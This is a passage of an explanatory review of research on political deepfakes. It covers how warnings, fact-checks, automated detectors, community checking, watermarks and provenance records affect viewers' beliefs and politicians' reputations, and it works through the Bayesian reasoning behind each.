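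| Confidence that the image is real | No warning | Mild warning (odds halved) | Strong warning (odds cut to a fifth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected scene | 80% | 67% | 44% |
| Scene the viewer is unsure about | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Surprising scene | 20% | 11% | 5% |

After the mild warning, the viewer still believes a fake of an expected scene. Only the strong warning lowers the viewer's confidence in that fake below 50%, and after that warning the viewer is also 95% sure that a surprising photograph is fake, even if a news agency took it.

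## Harm to a reputation after viewers recognise the fake

Warnings and close inspection are meant to help viewers recognise a fake. Recognition may not protect the person shown, though, because a fake video can have three separate effects. Viewers may believe the footage is authentic, believe what it claims about the person, or think worse of the person.

Each effect can occur without the others. Someone who is sure that a speech is forged may still suspect that the politician privately agrees with it, or like the politician a little less. In Dobber and colleagues' experiment, Dutch Christian Democrat voters did the opposite: they believed that their politician had joked about the crucifixion but forgave him.

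### A false claim about Christian refugees

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) measured all three effects in 802 Austrians, who each saw one Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The posts were based on a real interview in which she stressed the importance of Christian values in Europe. One group saw a clip of it with an accurate caption. The other three groups saw a caption claiming she had admitted that only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome.

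One of these three groups saw the unaltered clip. Another saw a "cheapfake", a video altered with ordinary editing tools. The researchers had cut sound from her other interviews into it. The third saw a deepfake, made with a voice imitator and synthetic lip movements, in which she said that refugees of this religion were particularly welcome. Participants then answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version of the post | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
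|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its own comparisons between the groups imply 2.73, so two digits have probably changed places.)

Viewers found the deepfake the least credible version, but it still lowered their opinion of von der Leyen's integrity by half a point compared with the genuine post. It also raised belief in the claim by about half a point, and the cheapfake raised it by slightly more. The effects are small. A rating of 4 is the middle of the scale, so the average viewer of the deepfake went from mildly doubting the claim to being undecided. Belief in three other false statements, about the EU in general, did not change.

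Weikmann and colleagues think that the sight and sound of von der Leyen saying the words stayed in viewers' memories and overrode their doubts about the video. But ordinary belief could also explain much of the result. Suppose a viewer starts out 30% confident that von der Leyen favours Christian refugees, and after watching thinks there is a 25% chance that the video is real. If it is real, the claim is true. If it is fake, the viewer has learned nothing and is still 30% confident. The viewer's confidence in the claim should then be

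0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.475

or about 48%. This viewer thinks the video is probably fake and still has good reason to believe the claim more than before. The average could also hide a minority who were completely fooled. If a fifth of viewers believed the deepfake and marked von der Leyen down by 2.5 points, the average would fall by half a point even if nobody else changed their mind.

The researchers tested whether credibility explained the false belief and found that it did not. But their analysis assumed that credibility works the same way in every group. Someone who trusts the deepfake has a reason to accept the claim about refugees, while someone who trusts the genuine post does not, so combining the groups could hide a real link.

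The measure of belief is also weak. It was a single question that resembled an earlier one about what the post had said, so some participants may have reported what they remembered from the post instead of what they believed. The caption may matter more than the footage. Viewers who saw a genuine clip with the false caption scored 3.87, which was not reliably different from any other group.

### Pelosi and Buma over several days

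A better test would reduce viewers' belief in the video and measure whether their opinion of the politician recovers. Hameleers, Van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber ran such a test in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), recruiting over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. According to Petrova, participants answered questions at the start, two days later, and three days after that.

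The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the deepfake shown to Americans, Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the Capitol rioters. In the one shown to Dutch participants, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivered an anti-immigrant monologue about protecting Dutch traditions from foreign influence. Both fake speeches contradicted what the public knew about the speaker. Straight after the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted its statements point by point, in the style of professional fact-checkers.

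In both countries people found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The damage did not extend to the causes. Americans who watched the Pelosi deepfake did not become more sympathetic to the riot. Petrova does not give the size of the fall, so it is hard to compare with the half point that von der Leyen lost.

The fact-checks further reduced belief in the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Among Americans, seeing the deepfake twice also increased the damage without making the video more believable. If the damage came only from leftover belief, it should have shrunk as belief fell and stayed the same after a second viewing. Together these results are the strongest evidence that a fake can hurt someone by a route other than belief. One such route is association, in which people who have just watched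 a fake Pelosi praise rioters connect her with them, whether or not they believe the video.

A point-by-point refutation may also be the wrong kind of correction, because readers can learn why a statement about the riot is false without learning that Pelosi never made it. The fact-checks did lower belief in the footage, though, so this can explain only part of the result.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fact-checks work much better. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, and a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced or eliminated the damage. The difference may be because the politician was fictitious, so viewers had no earlier opinion of him or her and no reason to think badly of the politician once they knew the scandal was invented. The fake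 scandals also involved misdeeds, which a fact-checker can say never happened, whereas the Pelosi deepfake was about her private sympathies, which a fact-checker cannot verify.

The damage to Pelosi and Buma had largely faded by the end of the week. Participants saw the deepfake once or twice and then went back to ordinary news, which reported no such statements from either politician. Outside an experiment, a deepfake can circulate for weeks. A second viewing deepened the damage in the United States, so recovery might be slower when people see a fake repeatedly.

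### Why supporters have more to lose

The politicians' ratings fell most among their own supporters. People who already disliked Pelosi or Buma hardly changed their ratings, mostly because those were already about as low as they could go.

Partial belief would give a similar result even if the scale had no lower limit. Suppose a supporter rates Pelosi 6 out of 7 and would drop her to 2 if convinced that she had praised the rioters, while an opponent rates her 1.5 and would drop her to 1. If both think there is a 15% chance that the video is real, the supporter's rating should fall by 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 points and the opponent's by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075.

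The harm also depends on the fake's content. Many of Pelosi's supporters liked her partly because she opposed the people who stormed the Capitol, and the fake speech undermined that reason for their support. An opponent who sympathised with the rioters might have thought better of her. This would also explain why Dutch Christian Democrats forgave the joke about the crucifixion but reacted badly to Buma's monologue. The joke gave them no reason to think their politician had changed sides.

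Motivated reasoning predicts that supporters will protect their own politician by dismissing the video. They may have dismissed it and still liked the politician less, because disbelief protects the politician from only the first of the three effects.

### Whether plausible fakes do the most harm

In *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies*, implausible deepfakes damaged the politician more than plausible ones did, even though people accept plausible fakes more readily.

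The two findings are compatible, because the harm a fake does depends both on how many people believe it and on how much worse believers then think of the person. In the 2022 Pelosi experiment, viewers accepted the plausible fake about 1.8 times as often as the implausible ones. If fakes did harm only through belief, an implausible fake would do more damage whenever it lowered believers' opinions more than about 1.8 times as much as the plausible one did. A call for Republicans and Democrats to come together would hardly lower anyone's opinion of Pelosi, while an attack on her own party might lower it a lot. Any harm that doesn't depend on belief, as in the 2026 study, would make the implausible fake even more harmful by comparison.

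A fake that matches a viewer's low opinion of someone can't lower that opinion much further. An opponent who is sure that a senator takes bribes learns nothing new from a forged video of the senator taking one. The video may still harden the opponent's opinion or give them something to share, but a rating scale can't show either effect if they already give the senator the lowest score.

The most harmful fake would probably show something disgraceful that even the person's admirers find believable. The fabricated scandals in the Irish research come closer to this than the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes do.

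### Irish politicians and a student's laptop

Murphy, Ching and colleagues, in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), asked a first-year undergraduate with no special training or equipment to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could, using tools anyone can find online. The invented stories were plausible but damaging, and their targets included Simon Harris, a leading member of the Irish government, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader.

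The 443 participants saw one fake story between two true ones. The fake was text, audio or video, depending on the group. After each story, participants said whether they remembered the event, what they thought of the politician and whether they would vote for him or her. The researchers waited until the end to ask whether any of the stories had been false.

*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of those who read the fake as text claimed to remember the event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better video made with a paid service. The paid-service video of Harris lowered people's willingness to vote for him by 23%, and the audio version lowered it by 31%, though the paper's abstract puts the largest reduction at 20%. The fakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions.

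The researchers concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text, although video seems to have the advantage here. They divided 443 people among several formats, so each percentage comes from a fairly small group, and the results for the two politicians conflicted. A larger study by the same university, with more than 2,000 people, found almost no difference in memory between video and text. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories* reports false memories in 23% of cases after a deepfake video and 22% after text. Voting intention fell by 4% after the video and by 13% after the text.

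Dan found the opposite, with fake videos doing substantial damage and text-only fakes doing none. The experiments used different stories, politicians and quality of video, and any of these differences could determine whether footage does more harm than the words alone. The technology mattered little in all of them, and Dan's deepfakes did no more harm than conventionally edited videos.

The Irish results are weaker evidence about harm after recognition than they first appear, because participants said how they would vote before the researchers asked them to identify the fake story. Between 76% and 78% then identified it correctly, but many may have become suspicious only because of the question. A third of participants also called a true story fake, so some of the correct answers probably came from general suspicion.

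A week later the researchers followed up with 300 people and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. By then they had told participants which stories were false, so the result shows that a clear explanation works but not how quickly a false memory would fade without one.

### The sceptical case

*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research published up to April 2024. Out of 2,004 papers, only 22 tested what deepfakes do to beliefs, memories or behaviour, or what makes people more susceptible to them. Several members of this team also ran the Irish study, so the two sources are not independent.

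Only six of the 22 papers compared deepfakes with another format, such as text. Two found that deepfakes were more credible and vivid, two found them no more credible than text, and two found them no better at creating false memories. The research on behaviour mostly concerned whether people would share a video. Some of it relied on people remembering whether they had shared a deepfake by accident, which leaves out everyone who never found out. Many researchers did not publish their videos, and few checked beforehand whether the videos were convincing, so a null result might mean only that the fake was unconvincing.

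None of the 22 papers followed participants over time, so the effects could have vanished within hours or grown without being measured. Ching and colleagues are particularly concerned about the sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but gradually forget why they dismissed it. A viewer who rejects a deepfake today might remember a month later only that there was something about the politician and the rioters.

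The 2026 study of Pelosi and Buma fills part of this gap and supports the sceptics, since the damage shrank over the week. People may take longer than a week to forget that a video was fake, though, so a sleeper effect over months remains possible. Weikmann and colleagues mention the sleeper effect as a possible explanation of their result, but their participants answered within minutes of seeing the post, far too soon for the effect to appear.

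The review shows that researchers have not demonstrated large or lasting harm from deepfakes, but the harm may not be small, since most of the experiments used a single video that viewers could see through. Newer fakes may be harder to dismiss. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), a research summary from Utah Valley University, reports that only 16.4% of participants correctly identified a deepfake after viewing it, while 58.7% were convinced that synthetic videos were real. Participants who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who said they were not at all familiar. If most viewers believe a video, its forger does not have to rely on the small, short-lived damage that remains after people recognise a fake.

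## Automated detectors and viewers who are already convinced

Viewers who find a picture plausible rarely look for flaws in it, but software can check every image it receives. The result still has to persuade people who already have an opinion, and how much it should change their minds depends on how sure they were.

### From training images to a verdict

To build a detector, developers show a neural network many images labelled real or synthetic and adjust the network until its answers match the labels. Given a new image, the trained network returns a score between 0 and 1. The developer or user then chooses a threshold, usually 0.5, and treats any image that scores above it as fake.

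The Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest held in 2019 and 2020, shows how hard automated detection is. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers supplied 23,654 videos of consenting people and 104,500 deepfakes made from them. The winning program, one of 2,116 entries, found the faces in a sample of frames and scored them. It classified 65% of 4,000 new videos correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

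Raising the threshold makes a detector flag fewer real images as fake but miss more fakes. Researchers use the AUC to judge the scores independently of the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image, so an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. A detector with a good AUC can still misclassify many images. In a test of political images from social media, the commercial tool Winston had an AUC of 86% but an accuracy of only 62%, because 0.5 was the wrong threshold for its scores.

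### Unfamiliar fakes and damaged files

A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. *Warning*, a study of cloned speech, found that detectors separated real from fake perfectly on the kind of data they were trained on. On unfamiliar data their AUC fell to 25%, meaning they usually rated real recordings as more likely to be fake than the cloned ones.

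Social media platforms also shrink and compress the files people upload, which can erase faint traces or add new ones. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the fine-grained noise in political images from social media with the noise in laboratory collections, and found differences in both the fake and the real pictures. Many laboratory collections use sharp portraits, while most of the political images were no better than 720p. A detector trained on sharp portraits may therefore misjudge an ordinary reposted photograph. Further compressing or blurring the political images made little difference to most detectors, probably because the platforms had already degraded the images.

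Ordinary filming conditions also make deepfakes harder to detect. In early 2025 an American judge asked researchers at Northwestern University for a deepfake of himself chopping wood. They replaced his face with other people's, and the detectors they tried failed to identify the fakes. The camera moved and zoomed, and the face was often small or partly hidden.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested 95 academic detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. On a standard benchmark, the detectors averaged 61% and human participants scored 74%. On clips that people had filmed at home on their own phones, the detectors averaged 54% and the participants scored 78%. Most of the participants' errors were fakes judged real, while most of the detectors' errors were real videos judged fake.

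### The person's reputation

A general detector, unlike one built for a single named person, uses no information about who is in the picture or whether they would behave that way, so a forger gains no advantage against it by choosing a scene that people expect. Its errors also shouldn't depend on what a viewer expects, so its verdict gives the viewer new information.

Detectors differ in how much the content of an image affects them. Two of the academic detectors with the best accuracy on political images analyse patterns in the image signal, which Lin and colleagues think makes them less sensitive to which politician appears. Other designs may be more sensitive to content.

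A detector that ignores who is shown also ignores useful evidence. The winning program from the contest gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake, and one of Vladimir Putin 8%. Groh and colleagues suggest that participants did better on these videos because they could ask whether the two leaders speak English or would say such things. The program had also trained on face swaps, whereas these fakes altered lip movements.

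### Political deepfakes and false evidence

Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated between 2018 and September 2025, mostly about American politics. Because most items were fake, a program that answered "fake" every time would have scored about 86% on the images and 81.5% on the videos.

The best AUC among the academic and government detectors was 74.8% for images and 73.7% for videos. Three detectors from an American government research programme did especially badly, and one classified 99% of the fake images as real. Commercial tools were much better on images. Four of the nine were more accurate than a program that labels everything fake, led by Reality Defender at 93.5%, while four others scored below 65%. None of the three commercial tools tested on video beat that program.

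The test was partly unfair to the detectors, because the researchers counted memes, cartoons and ordinary Photoshop edits as fakes. Some of the correct answers were also uncertain. Ten annotators judged each item by eye and were told that a highly improbable event might suggest fakery. They could therefore have missed plausible fakes, although the researchers then reviewed every item that any annotator had called real.

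*Can You Trust What You See?* tested how well detectors, people and chatbots could spot fakes of the photographs people submit in small legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods and receipts. It paired 200 real photographs with 1,200 synthetic versions from six recent generators. Three specialist detectors flagged almost no real photographs as fake, but they caught only 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes. The 136 human participants caught 65%, and four general chatbots averaged 44%. Fakes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image were the hardest to spot, and people caught 48.5% of them and the chatbots 5.9%.

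The two weakest detectors date from 2020 and 2023, so the result is better evidence of how fast detectors go out of date than of how well the best ones on sale perform. The pictures also showed objects, so nobody's reputation was involved, but people could still use everyday knowledge. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve them together, while all four chatbots accepted it.

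The accuracy of detectors in late 2026 is uncertain, because the newest of these tests appeared in June and commercial tools change often. On still images, the best paid tools can add real evidence, while free and older detectors are unreliable. On video, people have outperformed detectors in several direct comparisons. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that an algorithm beat people on still images of faces but did worse on video. One of the researchers told the University of Florida (2026) that videos give the human brain more to pick up on.

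### What a flag should do to a believer

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images. Its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18 in favour of the image being fake. A viewer who thought there was a 50% chance that the image was fake starts with odds of 1 to 1, and the flag raises them to 18 to 1, or about 95%. A viewer who thought the chance was 2% starts with odds of 1 to 49, and the flag raises them to 18 to 49, or about 27%.

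Counting gives the same result. Among 1,000 pictures for which the second viewer's level of confidence is accurate, 20 are fake, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 real ones, so only 18 of the 67 flagged pictures are fake.

Someone who keeps believing a fake after a detector correctly flags it may therefore be reasoning well from what they believed before. Their mistake may be starting with only a 2% chance that the picture was fake, because a plausible scene alone seldom justifies that much confidence.

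The same calculation works for real tools. Lin and colleagues published each tool's accuracy and the share of fakes it missed, and from these we can work out how many real items it flagged.

| Detector | Fakes flagged | Real items wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Viewer who starts at 2% | Viewer who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 18 | 27% | 95% |
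| AI or Not, images | 88% | 1 of 32 | 28 | 36% | 97% |
| Hive Moderation, images | 82% | 1 of 32 | 26 | 35% | 96% |
| Reality Defender, images | 94% | 4 of 32 | 7.6 | 13% | 88% |
| Hive Moderation, videos | 34% | 3 of 32 | 3.6 | 7% | 78% |
| AI or Not, videos | 83% | 19 of 32 | 1.4 | 3% | 58% |

(The paper's text says that Hive tended to misclassify real videos as fake, but its own figures show that Hive mostly missed fakes.)

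These ratios are rough because there were only 32 real items of each kind. One more false alarm would halve the figure for AI or Not on images. Reality Defender was the most accurate tool and caught the most fakes, but its flags are not the most persuasive because it also wrongly flagged more real pictures than the others.

Hive's 99.9% score for the White House toast picture does not take into account what a viewer knew about the dinner. Based on the average likelihood ratio for Hive's flags on images, someone who had read the guest list and was 80% confident that the picture was real should end up about 87% sure that it was fake. A score as high as 99.9% probably justifies more confidence than that.

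To bring the viewer who started at 2% up to 95%, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of 931. A detector that catches 90% of fakes could reach that ratio only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one real image in a thousand. A stricter threshold helps a little. If it cut the catch rate to 70% and the false alarms to 1%, the ratio would be 70 and the viewer would reach 59%. But more fakes would then pass without a flag, and some viewers would take the missing flag as proof that those images are genuine.

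### How people respond to a detector's verdict

In their second experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 9,492 people to judge short videos of unknown actors and told them that half were deepfakes. Participants gave their confidence on a slider, saw the contest-winning program's score, and could then change their answer. Among the 304 people the researchers had recruited and paid, accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. But the program was right about 80% of these videos, so copying its answer every time would have been more accurate.

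Participants changed their confidence in only 24% of trials, typically after three seconds. Their accuracy improved by 10.4 points on average when the program was right and fell by 2.7 when it was wrong or undecided. The program's confident mistakes on the deepfakes of Kim and Putin lowered accuracy much more. After seeing its low scores, some people abandoned good reasons for doubt, and the share who correctly identified the deepfake fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin.

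Later work found that people more often ignore advice they disagree with. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed about 41,000 judgements from ten experiments, including Groh and colleagues' deepfakes, medical images and hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they adopted its verdict 34% of the time if the AI was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. They were weak at telling good advice from bad (d′ about 0.43, calculated as for spotting fakes) and leaned strongly towards rejecting both. Across the disagreements, people ended up right about 52% of the time, but would have been right about 62% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

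These figures count only whether people switched answers. A viewer whose estimate that an image is fake rises from 2% to 27% after a flag has responded sensibly but would still answer "real", and this method would record them as ignoring the flag.

Berger and colleagues propose that one person and the AI decide separately, and that a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. This method was 4.45 points more accurate on average than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It would probably help less with a fake that fits popular beliefs, because the second person may expect the same scene as the first.

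In *PITCH* (2024), a study of faked phone calls, listeners became more confident in their judgement when a machine's verdict matched it, even when both were wrong. Someone who believed a plausible fake would therefore become more certain it was real if a detector also missed it.

People don't always correct their judgments after learning the truth. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants judged videos, received the correct answer for each one, and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on another. The published figures imply that participants repeated about half of their original mistakes and changed about a fifth of their correct answers to wrong ones. The changes from right to wrong suggest that many had forgotten the feedback, so stubbornness can't explain all the mistakes on the second viewing.

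None of these experiments varied what viewers believed beforehand. Groh and colleagues' later study of political speeches varied the share of fakes, but it did not tell participants this or include a detector. A brief search of research preprints found no experiment that gives viewers different expectations about a person and then shows them a detector's verdict.

The closest evidence concerns text. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), warnings lowered people's belief in news stories by about the same amount whether or not the fact-checker shared their politics. But in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), which tested markers that point out slanted wording, readers' politics often mattered more than the marker. Both liberals and conservatives were worse at spotting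 bias in statements they agreed with.

The missing experiment could use the toast picture. Researchers could show half the participants the state dinner's guest list, ask everyone how likely the picture is to be fake, then show them a flag along with the detector's error rates and ask again. Bayes' rule predicts a different final estimate for each starting estimate. If people who expected the scene changed their estimates less than the rule predicts, they would be resisting the detector's verdict as well as starting from a lower estimate.

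Most people also encounter fakes without suspecting them. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) found 51% accuracy among people who did not know to look for fakes, and noted that nobody had tested how a detector would affect such viewers.

### Checking together on Reddit

On r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum, members post images and videos and argue about whether they are real. Some posters already know the answer and are testing the others. After 12 hours, a bot publishes a score summarising commenters' opinions, along with the true answer if the poster has supplied it. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared the score with the true answer for 285 posts and found that the community was right about 72.3% of them.

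The community wrongly called 55 of the 166 real posts AI-made and missed 24 of the 119 AI-made ones. Its d′ was about 1.27, and it leaned slightly towards "fake", whereas participants in most experiments lean towards "real". A community verdict of "AI" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, so by itself it should raise a viewer's estimate of the probability that a post is AI-made from 2% to about 5%, much less than a good image detector should.

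Over the year of the study, the odds that members would call a real post AI-made rose by about 16% a month. They also seemed to catch more of the AI-made posts, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. As with general warnings about deepfakes, members became more inclined to call any post AI-made, but their ability to tell real from fake stayed about the same.

But commenters also give reasons. Of the comments that gave one, about 70% pointed to something visible or audible, such as odd hands, and only 3.9% traced the item to its source. Yet source-tracing appeared in 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions, because one person who finds the original can settle the matter for everyone. A news agency's original photograph, showing exactly where a forger altered it, could easily have a likelihood ratio in the thousands, and so could convince even the viewer who started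 at 2%.

In individual comments, people who discussed whether a scene could really happen concluded that it was AI-made 57% of the time. In the summaries, such arguments led to that conclusion only 30% of the time. Elmas thinks that quick objections cancel each other out, while explanations of how an odd scene came about remain. Part of the difference may arise because most of the summaries covered posts whose submitters did not know whether the scene was AI-made.

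The forum's rules probably reduced source-tracing, because they forbid members to reveal the answer to a challenge. Only 37% of the challengers gave the bot an answer, and they may have been unusually confident in their material. Only one challenge post was in the forum's deepfake category, so the study cannot show how well a community would judge a fake of a famous person that its members were inclined to believe.

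## Labels and provenance records

Labels, watermarks and provenance records attach information about an image's origin to the image, so viewers don't have to trace its source the way members of r/RealOrAI do. Of the two fake pictures of the White House state dinner, the toast picture had a SynthID watermark and the other had a visible Grok label.

### Three kinds of signal

A label is text or an icon visible on or beside an image. The tool that made the image may add it, as Grok did. A platform may also add one if the uploader declares the image synthetic or software finds signs of AI. A platform's label is therefore only as reliable as that declaration or software.

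An invisible watermark such as Google DeepMind's SynthID is a faint pattern that a generator spreads through an image's pixels and that matching software can find. Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, because a real photograph is very unlikely to contain the pattern by accident. Suppose a checker finds the mark in 90% of the images that should have it and wrongly reports it in one real photograph in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is then 9,000, so a viewer who gave an image a 2% chance of being fake should be more than 99% sure that it is fake once the checker finds the mark. But harmless illustrations carry the same mark as deepfakes, and a SynthID check can't identify images from tools that don't use it.

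A provenance record is a signed history attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, and which calls its records Content Credentials. A news photographer at the state dinner, for example, could use a camera that supports them.

1. When the photographer takes the picture, the camera writes a few statements about it, such as the time and the device. An image generator would instead write that an AI model made the picture.
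2. The camera then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the image changes. It signs the hash and the statements with a secret key, and a certificate identifies the owner of that key.
3. When an editor at the agency crops the picture, the editing program adds a new record. This one lists the original as its starting point, describes the crop and has its own signature, so the history grows with each edit.
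4. Anyone who receives the file can run a checking program. It recomputes the hash, tests the signatures and looks up the signers on a list of trusted certificates. If someone has altered the picture without recording it, the hashes no longer match.
5. A website or app can then show a small icon that opens the history. Viewers see nothing if the platform chooses not to display it.

A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show whether the signer is trustworthy or the caption is true. In the Austrian experiment on Ursula von der Leyen, a false caption accompanied an unaltered clip, which could have had a valid record.

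A missing record shows very little, because most cameras and phones have never made one. If 5% of genuine photographs reached viewers with a camera's record and no fakes did, a viewer who was 80% confident that a picture was real should still be 79% confident after finding no record. But if an agency attaches a record to every photograph it publishes, a picture attributed to that agency without one deserves suspicion. Labels, watermarks and records can all be lost before someone sees an image, sometimes by accident, so finding one is far more informative than not finding one.

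### Remembering the label

People also need to remember a label, because they often recall a clip long after they have scrolled past it. For *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld and colleagues showed 204 people, most of them young adults, 51 short clips of Joe Biden. In 27 of them, Biden's face and an imitation of his voice delivered statements the researchers had written. The text under each clip read either "actual video" or "Deepfake". After some questionnaires, participants saw the statements again and tried to remember which label each had carried.

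Participants correctly remembered whether a clip was a deepfake or genuine for 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the genuine clips. Their average d′ was 2.84, far higher than in any of the experiments where people judged clips without help. They more often misremembered a genuine clip as a deepfake than the reverse.

These figures probably overstate how well the labels worked. The study had no group without labels, so it cannot show how much of the success came from them. Many of the fake statements were also absurd, so participants could have worked out the answer from the words alone. On a scale that began at "extremely unbelievable", average ratings within each party ranged from about 1.3, for a plan to keep the Democrats in power for 100 years, to 3.4, for a call to wear masks until at least 2023.

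Participants who found the fake statements more believable overall were worse at remembering which clips were real (believability had a correlation of −0.37 with d′). This correlation compares people rather than clips. Tenhundfeld and colleagues did not report whether participants forgot the label on the mask clip more often than the labels on the absurd clips, which is the comparison that matters for fakes that match what viewers already believe. Participants also rated believability after the memory test, so wrongly remembering a clip as real may have led them to rate its statement as more believable.

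The advantage of Biden's critics is weaker than the paper's title implies. Neither party nor opinion of Biden made a significant difference to d′. The critics did better only in an analysis that held several other traits constant, including how believable each person found the fakes. Republicans found the fakes more believable than Democrats did, yet remembered the labels about as well. Something may have offset the critics' greater readiness to believe the statements. The researchers suggest that people think harder about a speaker they distrust, but participants who disliked Biden did not report watching more closely than those who liked him.

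Opinions of Biden did not change reliably over the session (3.68 before and 3.77 after). By contrast, deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma lowered their ratings even among viewers who doubted the footage. The Biden clips were a few seconds long and clearly labeled, while the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes were whole speeches.

### Using a video after learning that it is fake

People can remember a label perfectly and still be influenced by the video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this with two invented people in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. John Carter, a local official, seemed to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Amelia Palmer, a vegan influencer, seemed to confess to eating meat. Each confession had two versions with the same script, a real video of an actor and a deepfake.

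Before watching the video, some participants read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Everyone then rated whether the person was guilty and whether the video was fake, and explained their answers. The table gives the share of each group that judged the person guilty and mentioned the video as a reason. Each group had between 34 and 60 members.

| Video | Warning about this video | Carter guilty | Palmer guilty |
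|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | No | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake | Yes | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real | No | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real | Yes, wrongly | 65.8% | 78.9% |

The warning cut the deepfake's influence by a third or more, but about half of the warned viewers still relied on it. In a control group that watched Carter with noise covering the incriminating words, only 10.4% called him guilty because of the video. In an earlier experiment with the Carter deepfake, 52 of 75 warned participants agreed that it was fake, but 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that he was guilty.

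The last row shows the opposite danger. A false warning made people less willing to act on a genuine confession, which would help a politician caught on camera.

Some of the continued influence may be reasonable, for the same reason that someone who thought the von der Leyen deepfake was probably fake could still believe its claim a little more. Participants counted as believing the warning if they answered even "maybe yes" to whether the video was fake, so some of them probably still thought it might be real. This can't justify the video's influence on participants who were certain it was fake, but the published results do not separate them from the rest.

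Carter exists only in the experiment, so Clark and Lewandowsky say they also can't rule out that participants treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. A deepfake of a real official would not be part of such a story.

Spearing, Clark, Lewandowsky and others then ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver, half of them after a warning that the content was "likely to be false". The warning lowered belief in the politician's guilt, but never to the level found among people who had seen no video.

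In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the witness's reputation, using a voiceover that introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the bad reputation together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The warning reduced the effect more when the witness seemed credible, perhaps because there was more belief to remove. In the first experiment, British participants found the witness more convincing with an Indian accent than with a British one, possibly because they notice flaws more easily in speech like their own.

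Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using the accusation after the warning because the warning doesn't explain what happened. The deepfake is still their only source for who drove the car. If this is right, a label that also points to what really happened should work better than one that only calls the video fake.

All the accused people in these experiments were strangers to the participants. Spearing and colleagues expect that warnings may work better when a deepfake contradicts what a well-known person has said before, though they did not test this. When a fake matches what viewers already believe, even a perfect label can do little. Suppose a viewer is 70% sure that a senator takes bribes, then sees a fake video of the senator taking a bribe, with a label they fully trust. The viewer disregards the video but is still 70% sure. To measure whether a label has failed, researchers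 would need to compare viewers with people who had the same opinion of the senator but never saw the video.

### Believing that a face is AI-made

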